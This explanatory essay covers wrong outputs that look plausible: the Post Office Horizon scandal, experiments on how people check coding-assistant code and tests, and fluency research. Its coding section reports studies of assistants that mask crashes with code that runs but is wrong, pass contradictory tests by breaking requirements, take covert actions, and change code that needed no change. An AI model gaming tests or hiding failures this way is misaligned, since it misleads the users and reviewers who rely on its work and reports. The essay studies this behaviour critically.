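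The Post Office depended on Fujitsu too, because it couldn't diagnose software faults itself. But it could decide whether to request the keystrokes, and Fraser found that subpostmasters could not identify the causes of shortfalls without its co-operation. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have found their error by comparing two receivers on their own ship, but a subpostmaster needed information held by someone else to make a similar check.

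### What the companies knew

Some people at Fujitsu knew early that Horizon could get branch accounts wrong. In a February 2006 email about a fault that could corrupt cash transfers within a branch, an employee named Anne Chambers wrote that it had "been around for years" and affected a number of sites most weeks. Fraser dated its effects from 2000 to 2010 and found no indication that anyone had told the subpostmasters about it. He was also concerned by discussions inside Fujitsu about whether to give the Post Office damaging information about Horizon.

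The Post Office's knowledge is harder to establish, because Fraser didn't rule on who there knew what and when. In August 2015, it said publicly that there was no evidence that computer faults had caused money to go missing at the branches featured in a BBC programme. The Dalmellington bug came to light two months later. In July 2016, its solicitors acknowledged three bugs in a letter, but wrote that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty as the most likely cause of shortfalls. That same month, its board approved a strategy that described the organisation's IT as not fit for purpose.

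Also in 2016, the Post Office decided not to investigate some further reports and stood down the people it had assigned to them, although its chief executive had at first called for an urgent review. AECL had told hospitals that the Therac-25 could not have caused their patients' injuries, but it had at least sent engineers to look at the machine.

How long it took to detect Horizon's faults depends on who had to recognise them. A subpostmaster might suspect Horizon on the evening she did her accounts. Fujitsu's engineers had written evidence of a long-running fault by 2006. The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009 (Computer Weekly, *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*). The High Court reached its conclusion in December 2019, about twenty years after the first branches received the system. By then, even Worden accepted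 that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) dates the effects of the 29 faults on the experts' list to various years between 1999 and 2018, though not all of the faults affected accounts.

The public inquiry that followed, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), held 226 days of hearings and took oral evidence from 298 witnesses. The first volume of its report, published on 8 July 2025, covers the human cost and compensation. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, the inquiry found that senior people at the Post Office should have known the system was faulty, and that there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what had happened to them.

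In July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed that volume as its latest. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, from Post Office Scandal, a news site devoted to the case, gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest and described even that as very unlikely. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend any charges. Compensation has moved faster. Lloyd reports government figures showing that 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion by 30 September 2026, and that 87% of claims had been settled. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that, in June, Fujitsu had still not said what it would contribute.

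### The presumption that the computer was working

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, so a prosecutor who relied on Horizon's figures did not have to start by proving that Horizon worked.

Courts began applying this rule in criminal trials just as branches were getting Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament removed the requirement from April 2000. The courts then extended the older presumption that mechanical instruments work properly to computers.

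The case for the presumption is mainly practical. Trials use many records from phones, tills and banks, and proving that each system was sound would take a lot of time, usually over something nobody disputes. Defendants can also challenge the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then show that the record is reliable. The Law Commission also accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from data entered incorrectly.

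That view doesn't account for output that is wrong but plausible. The Dalmellington bug wasn't immediately detectable, and nobody had entered the wrong amount. But it looked like a data entry error, so a court reasoning this way would have blamed the person at the counter. For Horizon's bugs, the presumption was least justified in the cases where a defendant most needed to challenge it.

Her right to produce evidence to the contrary was also of little use when Fujitsu had the evidence, and she could hardly ask for an incident log she had never heard of. Even in *Bates*, with lawyers and experts on both sides, Fujitsu produced several thousand of its known-error records only during the trial and well after it.

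A high overall reliability can mislead a court as well. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day. If it got only one in 10 million wrong and branches opened 300 days a year, there would still be 180 wrong transactions a year. A court is judging a branch with an unexplained shortfall, not a random transaction, so it needs to know how often such shortfalls come from software and how often from theft or mistakes. It can't work that out from the error rate of one in 10 million without also knowing how common theft and mistakes are.

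Bringing back the old requirement might not have helped much, because someone at Fujitsu could have sincerely certified that Horizon was working. A duty on the prosecution to hand over a system's error logs and audit data would address the problem more directly. But applying that duty to every text message and breathalyser reading would be a heavy burden, so a reformed rule has to specify which evidence it covers. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the question in January 2025, when the presumption was still in force.

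### How much the form of the output explains

A false shortfall looked the same as a real one, so the Post Office could suspect the subpostmaster. For a single unexplained sum, that was a plausible first guess, because people do miscount cash and a few steal it. Someone at the Post Office who believed Horizon's figure over a subpostmaster's word may have shown automation bias, or may just have chosen the explanation that seemed more likely, like the clerk with the cash deliveries.

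The form of the output mattered most in a 2010 bug that affected about 60 branches. If a subpostmaster with a discrepancy cancelled the end-of-period process and then completed it in the same session, the discrepancy disappeared from her screen but remained in the central accounts, so she might have nothing to report. Jenkins wrote at the time that users might not notice, because the system showed no explicit message with the final balance.

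The lack of error messages doesn't explain most of the delay. The bugs of 2007 and 2013 also produced wrong figures without a message, but Fujitsu identified them quickly once enough people had complained or a complaint had reached the right engineers. The fault in Chambers's email did give explicit signals, yet it went on for years. Worden testified that the underlying problem could freeze the system, and the Post Office argued that Fujitsu's automatic reports had picked up cases of it. An error message at the branch would have given subpostmasters evidence to show a court, but explicit evidence did little good while it stayed inside Fujitsu.

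Subpostmasters couldn't access the keystroke records, so they couldn't prove what had happened in their own branches. The companies also concealed bugs they knew about, which kept subpostmasters from learning that the same thing had happened in other branches and made each new complaint look like an isolated case.

The Post Office also had little financial reason to investigate shortfalls. If a subpostmaster paid £2,000 to cover a false one, the Post Office lost nothing, while an investigation would have taken time and possibly required a fee to Fujitsu. As cases accumulated, admitting a serious fault became riskier because it would cast doubt on more earlier debts and convictions. The Post Office described the litigation as "an existential threat" to its business, and Computer Weekly puts its spending on the case at more than £100 million.

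The Post Office had evidence that complaints should be taken seriously. Its staff sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year, which subpostmasters could dispute by phone. Of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander, 23% turned out to be wrong. These were errors by Post Office staff rather than by the software, but they show that subpostmasters who disputed a figure were quite often right. It is impossible to say how often they were right about Horizon itself, because Fraser found that Fujitsu had never kept reliable figures on how many reported problems turned out to be bugs.

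## Coding assistants: silent defects compared with failed checks

A subpostmaster could not see how Horizon had arrived at a figure, but a programmer who uses a coding assistant (a language model that writes and edits programs) can read the code and run it with any input she likes. If she accepts a wrong result, lack of access can't be the reason.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed regular users of generative AI, then ran an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. The participants worked with a coding agent, an assistant that edits the program itself and reports back when it has finished.

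### Six tasks and three kinds of code

Each participant did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, silently wrong once and visibly wrong once. The correct code and the silently wrong code passed a set of automatic checks. The visibly wrong code failed them, and a comment beside the failure pointed out the fault. The code had to pass before participants could hand in a task, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

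In the billing task, the agent had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The silently wrong version also left out refunds because it treated them as cancellations. Three possible tests (with invented amounts) show how easily someone could check this code and miss the defect.

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
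| One approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The second test is sensible because cancellations are part of the task, but only the third exposes the defect. A participant could also find the defect by reading the code.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate varied widely by task. In billing, 9 of 12 participants (75%) fixed the defect, but only 1 of 12 (8%) did in a task that merged overlapping class times. In that task, an extra equals sign made the agent's code also merge back-to-back classes, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became one class from nine to eleven.

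After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they had left the defect in place (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was also a weak indicator of which tasks were hard. It averaged 4.50 for billing and 4.08 for the class times, which almost everyone got wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer figure includes time spent repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that taking more time would have helped. Longer average times didn't correspond to higher success rates across the six tasks either. Billing had the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes, and the highest success rate, while participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class times task and nearly all missed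 the defect.

Skill seems to have mattered more. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

### Where the checking failed

The researchers followed each of the 71 cases from the agent's first version to the end of the task. In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the required checks, which had passed. In 40, the participant examined a risk connected with the task's requirements. This produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, and the participant recognised the defect in 30. Participants fixed 26 of those 30 defects, plus two others without going through these stages.

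The other 43 cases ended in different places.

| How the attempt failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Further checks were too general to expose the defect | 23 |
| The participant examined a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The evidence showed the defect, but the participant didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

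By far the largest group reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Neither check was likely to find the defect. In the billing task, the supplied example did not test a refund, so rerunning it could not show whether refunds worked.

The programmer's job is harder than that of the participants in Manzey's space capsule study, who only had to open a few readings, because she has to think of a test before she can run it. One of the programmers studied noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, so she tried it and saw the program fail. Running such a test takes seconds, so most of the work of checking is thinking of what to test.

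Only five of the 43 failures involved people who had evidence against the code and didn't recognise it. They resemble the capsule operators who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In 34 of the failures, the participant never produced any such evidence, so they were wrong to trust the code but weren't disregarding evidence.

Passing the checks was also a poor sign of correctness in this study. The agent's first version passed in four of the six tasks but was wrong in two of those four. A pass therefore left a 50% chance of a defect, far higher than the 2% error rate in the invented example of Bayes' rule. Participants couldn't have known this in the first round, and one said the tasks felt low stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. Trusting a pass is harder to excuse in a real billing system.

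### The effect of seeing a failure

Overall, participants in the experiment fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. This doesn't support what some people said in the earlier interviews, that a visible failure made them start checking again.

Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success may undo the effect.

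The second figure, 9%, comes from only six participants and looks too low for this explanation. If their extra care had only worn off, they should have caught about 39%, like people who hadn't yet seen a failure. Perhaps one correct task made them far more careless than those people, but it seems more likely that several of the six were weaker programmers or unlucky. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the two figures still come from different people. The researchers call the result suggestive.

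The change between the two rounds was larger and better supported. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done, so many learned that they had submitted wrong code with high confidence. One participant said this made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly.

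About 92% of participants did some extra checking in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Learning about a specific silent defect may be more useful than seeing a crash, because it shows people what their checks have missed. Practice could also explain the improvement, as everyone had done three tasks by then and no group went without the results.

### Differences between the silent and visible defects

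The experiment does not directly test crashes against plausible wrong outputs, because the two kinds of defect differed in much more than the signal. In the billing task, the visibly wrong code returned an empty result for valid charges. In two other tasks, it returned nothing usable. Anyone who ran that code once would probably have noticed the fault without a failed check.

The comment then explained what was wrong, more clearly than most real error messages do, and the participant could not continue until the code passed. Participants therefore had a cruder fault to find, an alert that it existed, an explanation of it and a requirement to fix it. The researchers say that participants readily identified visible failures, but they don't give a success rate to compare with the 39%. Such a rate would mean little anyway, because nobody could hand in code that still failed.

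A cleaner experiment would have the same refund bug in both versions but a refund test in only one version's checks. Wickens and colleagues came closer to this design with their diagnostic aid, which gave either no advice or wrong advice after the same initial period without errors.

The average of 39% also depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. If they had replaced the class times task with another as easy as billing, the average would have been about 51%. The tasks were short, and participants had no colleagues, customers or later consequences to worry about. The experiment is fairly convincing evidence that people can check an assistant's code, miss a plausible defect and feel sure of the result, but it can't show how much of this a failed check would have prevented.

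### Judging the assistant's own tests

A programmer who has trouble thinking of a test could ask the assistant for one. She then has to judge whether the test is right, and people are bad at this too. Kaufman, Murali and two colleagues (2026) studied this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals.

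An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false. Each participant saw ten functions (small pieces of a program), each with a description and an assertion that a language model had written about its result. Participants assumed that the function was correct and judged whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions in the study's collection were wrong.

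Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions but only 49% of incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds, whether or not they had judged the assertion correctly.

One function, called "common", takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, in order and without duplicates. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion computes the expected answer from the first list without removing the duplicate, so it expects [1, 1] and would raise an error although the function is right. Of the participants shown the correct assertion for this function, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those shown the incorrect one saw that it was wrong. This was the largest gap among the 26 functions, and the mistake is quite difficult to find by reading. But running the assertion on those two lists would raise an error immediately,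 so the mistake stays hidden only until someone tests an input that triggers it.

By the study's overall figures, a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. At these rates, a programmer who reviewed 100 correct and 100 incorrect assertions would approve 74 of the correct ones and 51 of the incorrect ones. Of the assertions she approved, 59% would be correct, compared with 50% of all 200.

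Participants who accepted an incorrect assertion took an average of 97 seconds, and those who caught it took 123. These participants didn't have to repair anything, so their times are better evidence that finding a fault takes longer than missing one than the task times in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Unlike in that experiment, experience made no measurable difference.

Kaufman and Murali also showed most of the assertions with a plain English explanation and the rest without one. The explanations didn't make people more accurate. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation, but more confident than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99).

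A follow-up with ten more programmers, who talked through their reasoning, suggests why programmers miss incorrect assertions. The natural way to refute an assertion is to find a counterexample. Participants used one in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. A programmer with the same habit would miss the billing defect, because a total of $40 gives no reason to think of refunds.

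The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and the researchers selected functions that had an incorrect assertion. The 49% therefore measures how well people review assertions, not how often a current assistant writes a wrong test. The study also included no crashes, so it compares right outputs with wrong ones rather than silent failures with visible ones.

### Fixes that only remove the crash

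Programmers often turn to an assistant because something has crashed. They ask it to stop the crash, which it can do without repairing the fault.

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a blog post from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a developer who suspected that their code had been copied. The developer ran Vendetect, a tool that searches one collection of code for parts copied from another. When the tool crashed, the developer asked Anthropic's Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote the function.

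Vendetect's author, who had written the function months before, reviewed the change and found Claude's explanation plausible. The new code stopped the crash, but the output was now empty and the unit tests (small tests of individual parts) failed.

The original function had been fine. The developer's code contained two files whose names differed only in the case of one letter, and Macs treat such names as the same by default. Git, the program Vendetect uses to read the code, reported an error about this. Vendetect passed the error on, but followed it with a long list of function calls that made it easy to miss. The error message contained the real cause, but both the developer and Claude apparently followed the list instead. The author later rewrote the message to make it clearer.

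An empty output from a tool that looks for copied code can easily mean that there is no copied code, though it would be a strange result from most programs. A developer without tests might have concluded that the suspicion of copying was unfounded. Here the tests failed visibly and the reviewer knew what the output should look like, so the defect didn't last.

Jamie Twiss, chief executive of a company that makes risk models for lenders, thinks this kind of fix has become more common. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2026), he argued that newer assistants avoid crashes by producing code that runs but only seems to do what the user wanted.

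Twiss wrote a very short Python program that loaded a table, added 1 to each entry in a column called "index_value" and stored the results in a new column. The table had no such column, so Python stopped with a missing-column error. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. No correction to the code could supply the missing data, so he counted an answer as helpful if it drew attention to the missing column.

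The versions of GPT-4 mostly did that, for example by writing code that listed the table's actual columns. GPT-5 gave code that ran every time. The code added 1 to each row's position in the table. Since Python counts rows from 0, the new column would normally contain 1, 2, 3 and so on, which looks plausible but is unrelated to the missing data. Twiss saw a similar but less consistent trend in versions of Claude.

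He guessed that the cause was companies training assistants partly on what users do with the suggestions, where code counts as a success if it runs and the user accepts it. If many of those users are inexperienced, they will accept code that runs but is wrong, and the training will reward the assistant for producing more of it. The experiments above make it plausible that users accept wrong code, since people in them did so with confidence. But the test can't show how any company trained its models, and other causes would produce the same answers.

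### Objections to Twiss's test

The test's one strength is that it gives older and newer models the same impossible problem, so a change in the answers can't come from a change in the tasks. But it uses only one problem. "Index" is also the usual name for the row labels in this kind of table, so a model that read "index_value" as the row's position made a guess that a human programmer might also have made. A missing column called "income" would have been a better test.

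The instruction to return only code also ruled out the best answer, which was to say in prose that the column doesn't exist. GPT-4 worked around the instruction within the code or ignored it, so the instruction can't explain the whole difference between GPT-4 and newer models. Some of the difference may come from newer models following instructions more literally.

A larger study shows how much such wording can matter. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks in which the tests contradicted the written requirements. A model could pass only by violating the requirements, so every pass was a failure that someone watching the test results would take for success. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% when asked only to meet the specification and pass the tests, but 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test.

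On a harder set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 54% even with the strict wording. Adding an explicit option to stop and ask for a person cut this to 9%. The same option cut the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. A user who asks for "code only" doesn't give the assistant this option.

The study gives mixed evidence on whether newer models are worse. Stronger models generally had higher rates, but among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 had lower rates than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, the opposite of the trend Twiss described.

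Twiss also sorted the answers into helpful and harmful ones himself, and the criteria used for sorting can change the result. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that it had found covert actions in 57% of GPT-5's attempts at an impossible coding task. The rate for that task fell to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. Twiss was judging whether code was useful, not whether it was deceptive, but with one person sorting ten answers per model, a few doubtful cases could change the results considerably.

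### A larger share of silent defects and a larger number

The share of failures that are silent rises if assistants hide their crashes, but it also rises if they get better at avoiding crashes. So even if most of the failures that programmers see today are silent, that alone doesn't show that assistants have started to hide crashes. The invented figures below compare an older assistant with two possible successors on the same 100 tasks.

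| | Older assistant | Crashes repaired | Crashes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 87 | 65 |
| Crashes | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Runs but is wrong | 10 | 8 | 30 |
| Silent share of all failures | 25% | 62% | 86% |
| Chance that code that runs is wrong | 14% | 8% | 32% |

Users of either successor would find that crashes had become rare and that most of the remaining failures were silent, even though the first would be safer than before and the second much more dangerous. Twiss's claim depends on the last column. A proper test would run older and newer models on the same varied tasks and count how many of the old crashes became correct code and how many became silent defects.

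*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that newer versions within a model family typically produce fewer bugs overall, but that larger models still have trouble with deeper reasoning about what a program means. The remaining errors may well be harder to see, even when there are fewer of them.

Coding assistants also still make visible errors. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that every model it tested frequently made basic mistakes, such as using a library without importing it or confusing types of data. Its comparison of programming languages also shows that whether a fault causes a crash depends on the language as well as the assistant. If a program adds the number 21 to the text "21", for instance, Python stops with an error, while JavaScript joins the two and returns "2121" without reporting an error.

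### Results from other models

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested four models on 50 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with each model trying every bug five times. Some runs could end without a patch (a proposed change to the code). When there was a patch, Mehta checked it with the project's own tests. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows how often a patch that a user received would have been wrong.

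| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% |

GPT-5 always delivered a patch, so a manager who counted finished jobs would have ranked it first and Gemini last. But Gemini's patches were much more likely to be right. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5's patches failed in all five runs.

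Mehta describes Gemini's missing patches as honest failures, which is a little generous. In the five tasks where Gemini never delivered a patch, the record shows it repeating the same few commands, so it seems to have got stuck. This hardly matters to the user, who knows she has no patch, just as a spreadsheet user who sees #VALUE! knows the formula has failed.

The newest of the four models is Gemini 3.1 Pro and the oldest is Llama 4 Maverick, so this table is also evidence against a general decline. That evidence is inconclusive because the models come from four different companies. The tests may also have rejected some good patches, most likely patches for the eight bugs that no model fixed.

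For almost every bug, a model passed either in all five runs or in none. The wrong patches for a bug also resembled each other far more than patches for different bugs did, though some of that similarity is expected because any two attempts at the same bug will share code. The pass rates alone are a reason not to treat agreement between runs as confirmation that a patch is correct.

In a second part of the study, Mehta repaired the bug before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The right response was to leave the code alone. All four models changed it in 60% to 90% of runs.

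As with the missing column, Vendetect's file names and the contradictory tests, the user or experimenter here asked for a code change when the right response was to leave the code unchanged, and the assistants often changed it anyway. There is good evidence, from several companies' models, that assistants produce plausible wrong outputs in this situation. The evidence that newer models do this more than older ones is weak, and for some models it suggests the opposite.

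Newer agents still have trouble with silent defects, including their own. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5, as they extended programs in stages, where an error in one stage could carry over into the next. The researchers used tests hidden from the agents to detect when a stage had failed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

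Without a signal that the previous stage had failed, the agents barely changed how they worked. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its actions on testing both after a failed stage and after a successful one. Agents usually stopped when their own tests passed, although this was weak evidence that their code would pass the hidden tests.

A coding agent can leave a silent defect without turning a crash into one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its tests but was insecure. In 42 of them, the agent had kept a dangerous function call that was already in the code it received, and in 22 it had left out a security measure that the task required. The study covered only confirmed failures, so these numbers don't show how common such defects are.

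*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes eight weeks of failures in a single working system built on language models, including errors that the system turned into plausible output. In the kind of failure that worried the researchers most, every component worked, yet the user received a confident, well-written report of a crisis that didn't exist. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, though they stopped 87% from happening again. A person reading the output was the most effective way to detect failures.

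Explicit signals don't always help agents. In *FeatureArc*, agents whose final tests failed usually dismissed the result. They ran the same test on the original code, to check whether the failure predated their changes, in only 23 of 321 cases.

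## Whether fluent text is checked less

A language model's wrong answers usually have the same good grammar, sensible order and confident tone as its right ones, and some researchers think this is why people accept the wrong ones. The idea draws on psychological research into processing fluency, which is how easily people read or take in information.

Two claims about fluent text need separate evidence. The first is that people believe a statement more readily if it is easy to read. The second is that people check easy text less, because difficult text makes them slow down and think. Psychologists have tested both, mostly with coloured letters and awkward typefaces, and found much less support for the second.

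### Easy reading and belief

*Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) describes a study in which 229 undergraduates judged whether 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some appeared in colors that are easy to read on a white screen (blue or red), and others in colors that are harder to read (green, yellow or light blue). The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

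*The differential effects of fluency* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) found that people judged easier statements slightly more believable. The two averages differed by 13% of a standard deviation (d = 0.13). If you picked one judgment of each kind at random, the easier statement would be rated more believable about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in, and its effect is larger and much better documented. Silva and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 70 studies that estimated it at d = 0.49. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) have since gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Results for visual ease are much less consistent. The studies that Silva and colleagues list report effects from 0.12 to 1.65, a suspiciously wide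 range for such similar experiments.

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, then tested colour contrast in two online studies. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but they were no more inclined to believe them. After combining their results with the published ones, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect on belief may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

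Ease of processing can raise belief, but the good evidence for this comes from repetition, and a chatbot's answer to a new question isn't a repeated statement. Work by Silva and colleagues also suggests that not all kinds of ease are the same. They used feedback to teach people that easily processed statements were false. People learned this more readily when the ease came from colour than when it came from repetition, and those who had learned it for colour didn't apply it to repeated statements. We may therefore learn little about well-organised paragraphs from a finding about text colour.

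People can learn the opposite association, which suggests that they learn what ease means partly from experience. Relying on ease may also be reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth and sometimes makes mistakes.

Readers may have learned to put some trust in good prose in a similar way. Somebody who writes a clear, orderly page about the rights of bus passengers has usually looked them up. But a language model can write just as clearly about a law that doesn't exist. A reader who still trusts clear writing out of habit is in the same position as the user in the Bayes example who moved to a system whose errors mostly look fine. This is speculation, but it would explain over-trust without assuming that anybody mistakes the pleasure of reading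 for evidence.

All these experiments are limited here because they measure belief rather than checking. A student who sees "Osorno is in Chile" on a screen can answer true or false, but she can't look it up. She might believe an easy-to-read statement slightly more and still check it if she had the chance.

### Hard type and trick questions

The second claim would connect fluency to checking, and a famous experiment once supported it. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

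Half the students took the test in normal type and half in type that was hard to read. Those with the normal type solved 1.90 problems on average, and those with the hard-to-read type solved 2.45. Alter and colleagues suggested that the students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought more carefully. If that were right, designers would have an easy remedy for plausible wrong outputs, because they could make people check an answer by printing it in type that is hard to read.

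The result didn't hold up in later experiments. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 people in total. Only the original found a significant benefit from hard-to-read type. Across all the experiments, participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in normal type and 1.42 in hard-to-read type. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved with hard-to-read type to 0.05 more, so even the upper end is about a tenth of the original difference. One online experiment supplied most of the participants, but there was still no significant difference when each experiment counted equally.

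Meyer and colleagues also worked out what had probably gone wrong. Nearly all of the original difference came from a single problem, about machines that make widgets. Of the 20 students given hard-to-read type, 16 solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 given normal type. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The group given normal type was apparently, by chance, unusually weak on that problem. If they had done as well as other Princeton students, the experiment would have given p = 0.36, and probably nobody would have tried to repeat it.

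One defence of the original finding was that hard type helps only people who can solve the problems once they think. This is a fair objection, because extra thought doesn't help somebody who can't do the arithmetic. Meyer and colleagues tested it in two of the experiments by telling participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. The 2,145 people who then got all three problems right clearly had the ability. Before the hint, they had averaged 2.46 correct answers in normal type and 2.45 in hard type.

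When people had fallen for a tempting answer, telling them plainly that it was wrong gave them a signal they could use, but the hard-to-read type did not. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) also found, in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, that such type didn't help, regardless of people's skill with numbers.

In the four experiments that recorded times, participants took about 53 seconds with hard-to-read type and 50 with normal type. They may have spent the extra three seconds making out the letters. An earlier study found no sign that hard-to-read type made people less confident in their answers, which it should have done if it made the problems seem harder.

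Another test that Meyer and colleagues discuss is closer to catching a mistake in somebody else's text. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the story is about Noah. In an experiment published in 2008, people noticed the wrong name more often when the question was in hard-to-read type. Meyer and Frederick tried to replicate this result but could not.

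The evidence that hard-to-read type improves memory is stronger than the evidence that it improves reasoning. Meyer and colleagues suggest that slow reading may help people remember words without helping them think. It could still be true that people check fluent text less, but the experiments that seemed to show that they check hard-to-read text more don't support it.

### The length of a chatbot's answer

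Experiments with language models use actual errors and more natural text. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people, most of them in professional jobs, 15 questions from a version of a well-known critical thinking test. Each question came with an answer from GPT-5 that reasoned step by step and ended in "yes" or "no". The participants judged whether the whole answer was correct.

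Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning unchanged, so the conclusion no longer followed. This made the task easier than most real ones in one respect, because participants could catch the error by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning, without consulting an outside source.

Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length. They estimated that participants caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Participants judged each answer either correct or incorrect, so tossing a coin would have caught 50%. The next table shows how often participants approved the answers. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of all answers are correct.

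| Length of answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 76% | 49% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 64% |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 53% |

A participant's approval carried no useful information for short answers and very little for long ones. Approval was more informative when programmers judged a model's assertions, where the same calculation gave 59%.

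Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium-length answers would do best, based on an earlier study of note-taking in which people liked having a lot of help from AI but did better on a test after a moderate amount. Their data do not fully support their recommendation that designers deliberately limit the length of answers.

Each group contained only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so the 54% could mean that the few errors in the medium group were easy to spot. The statistical model allowed for differences between questions, but it can't do much with so few of them. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The researchers also divided the answers into thirds by length after GPT-5 had written them, instead of writing short, medium and long versions of the same answer.

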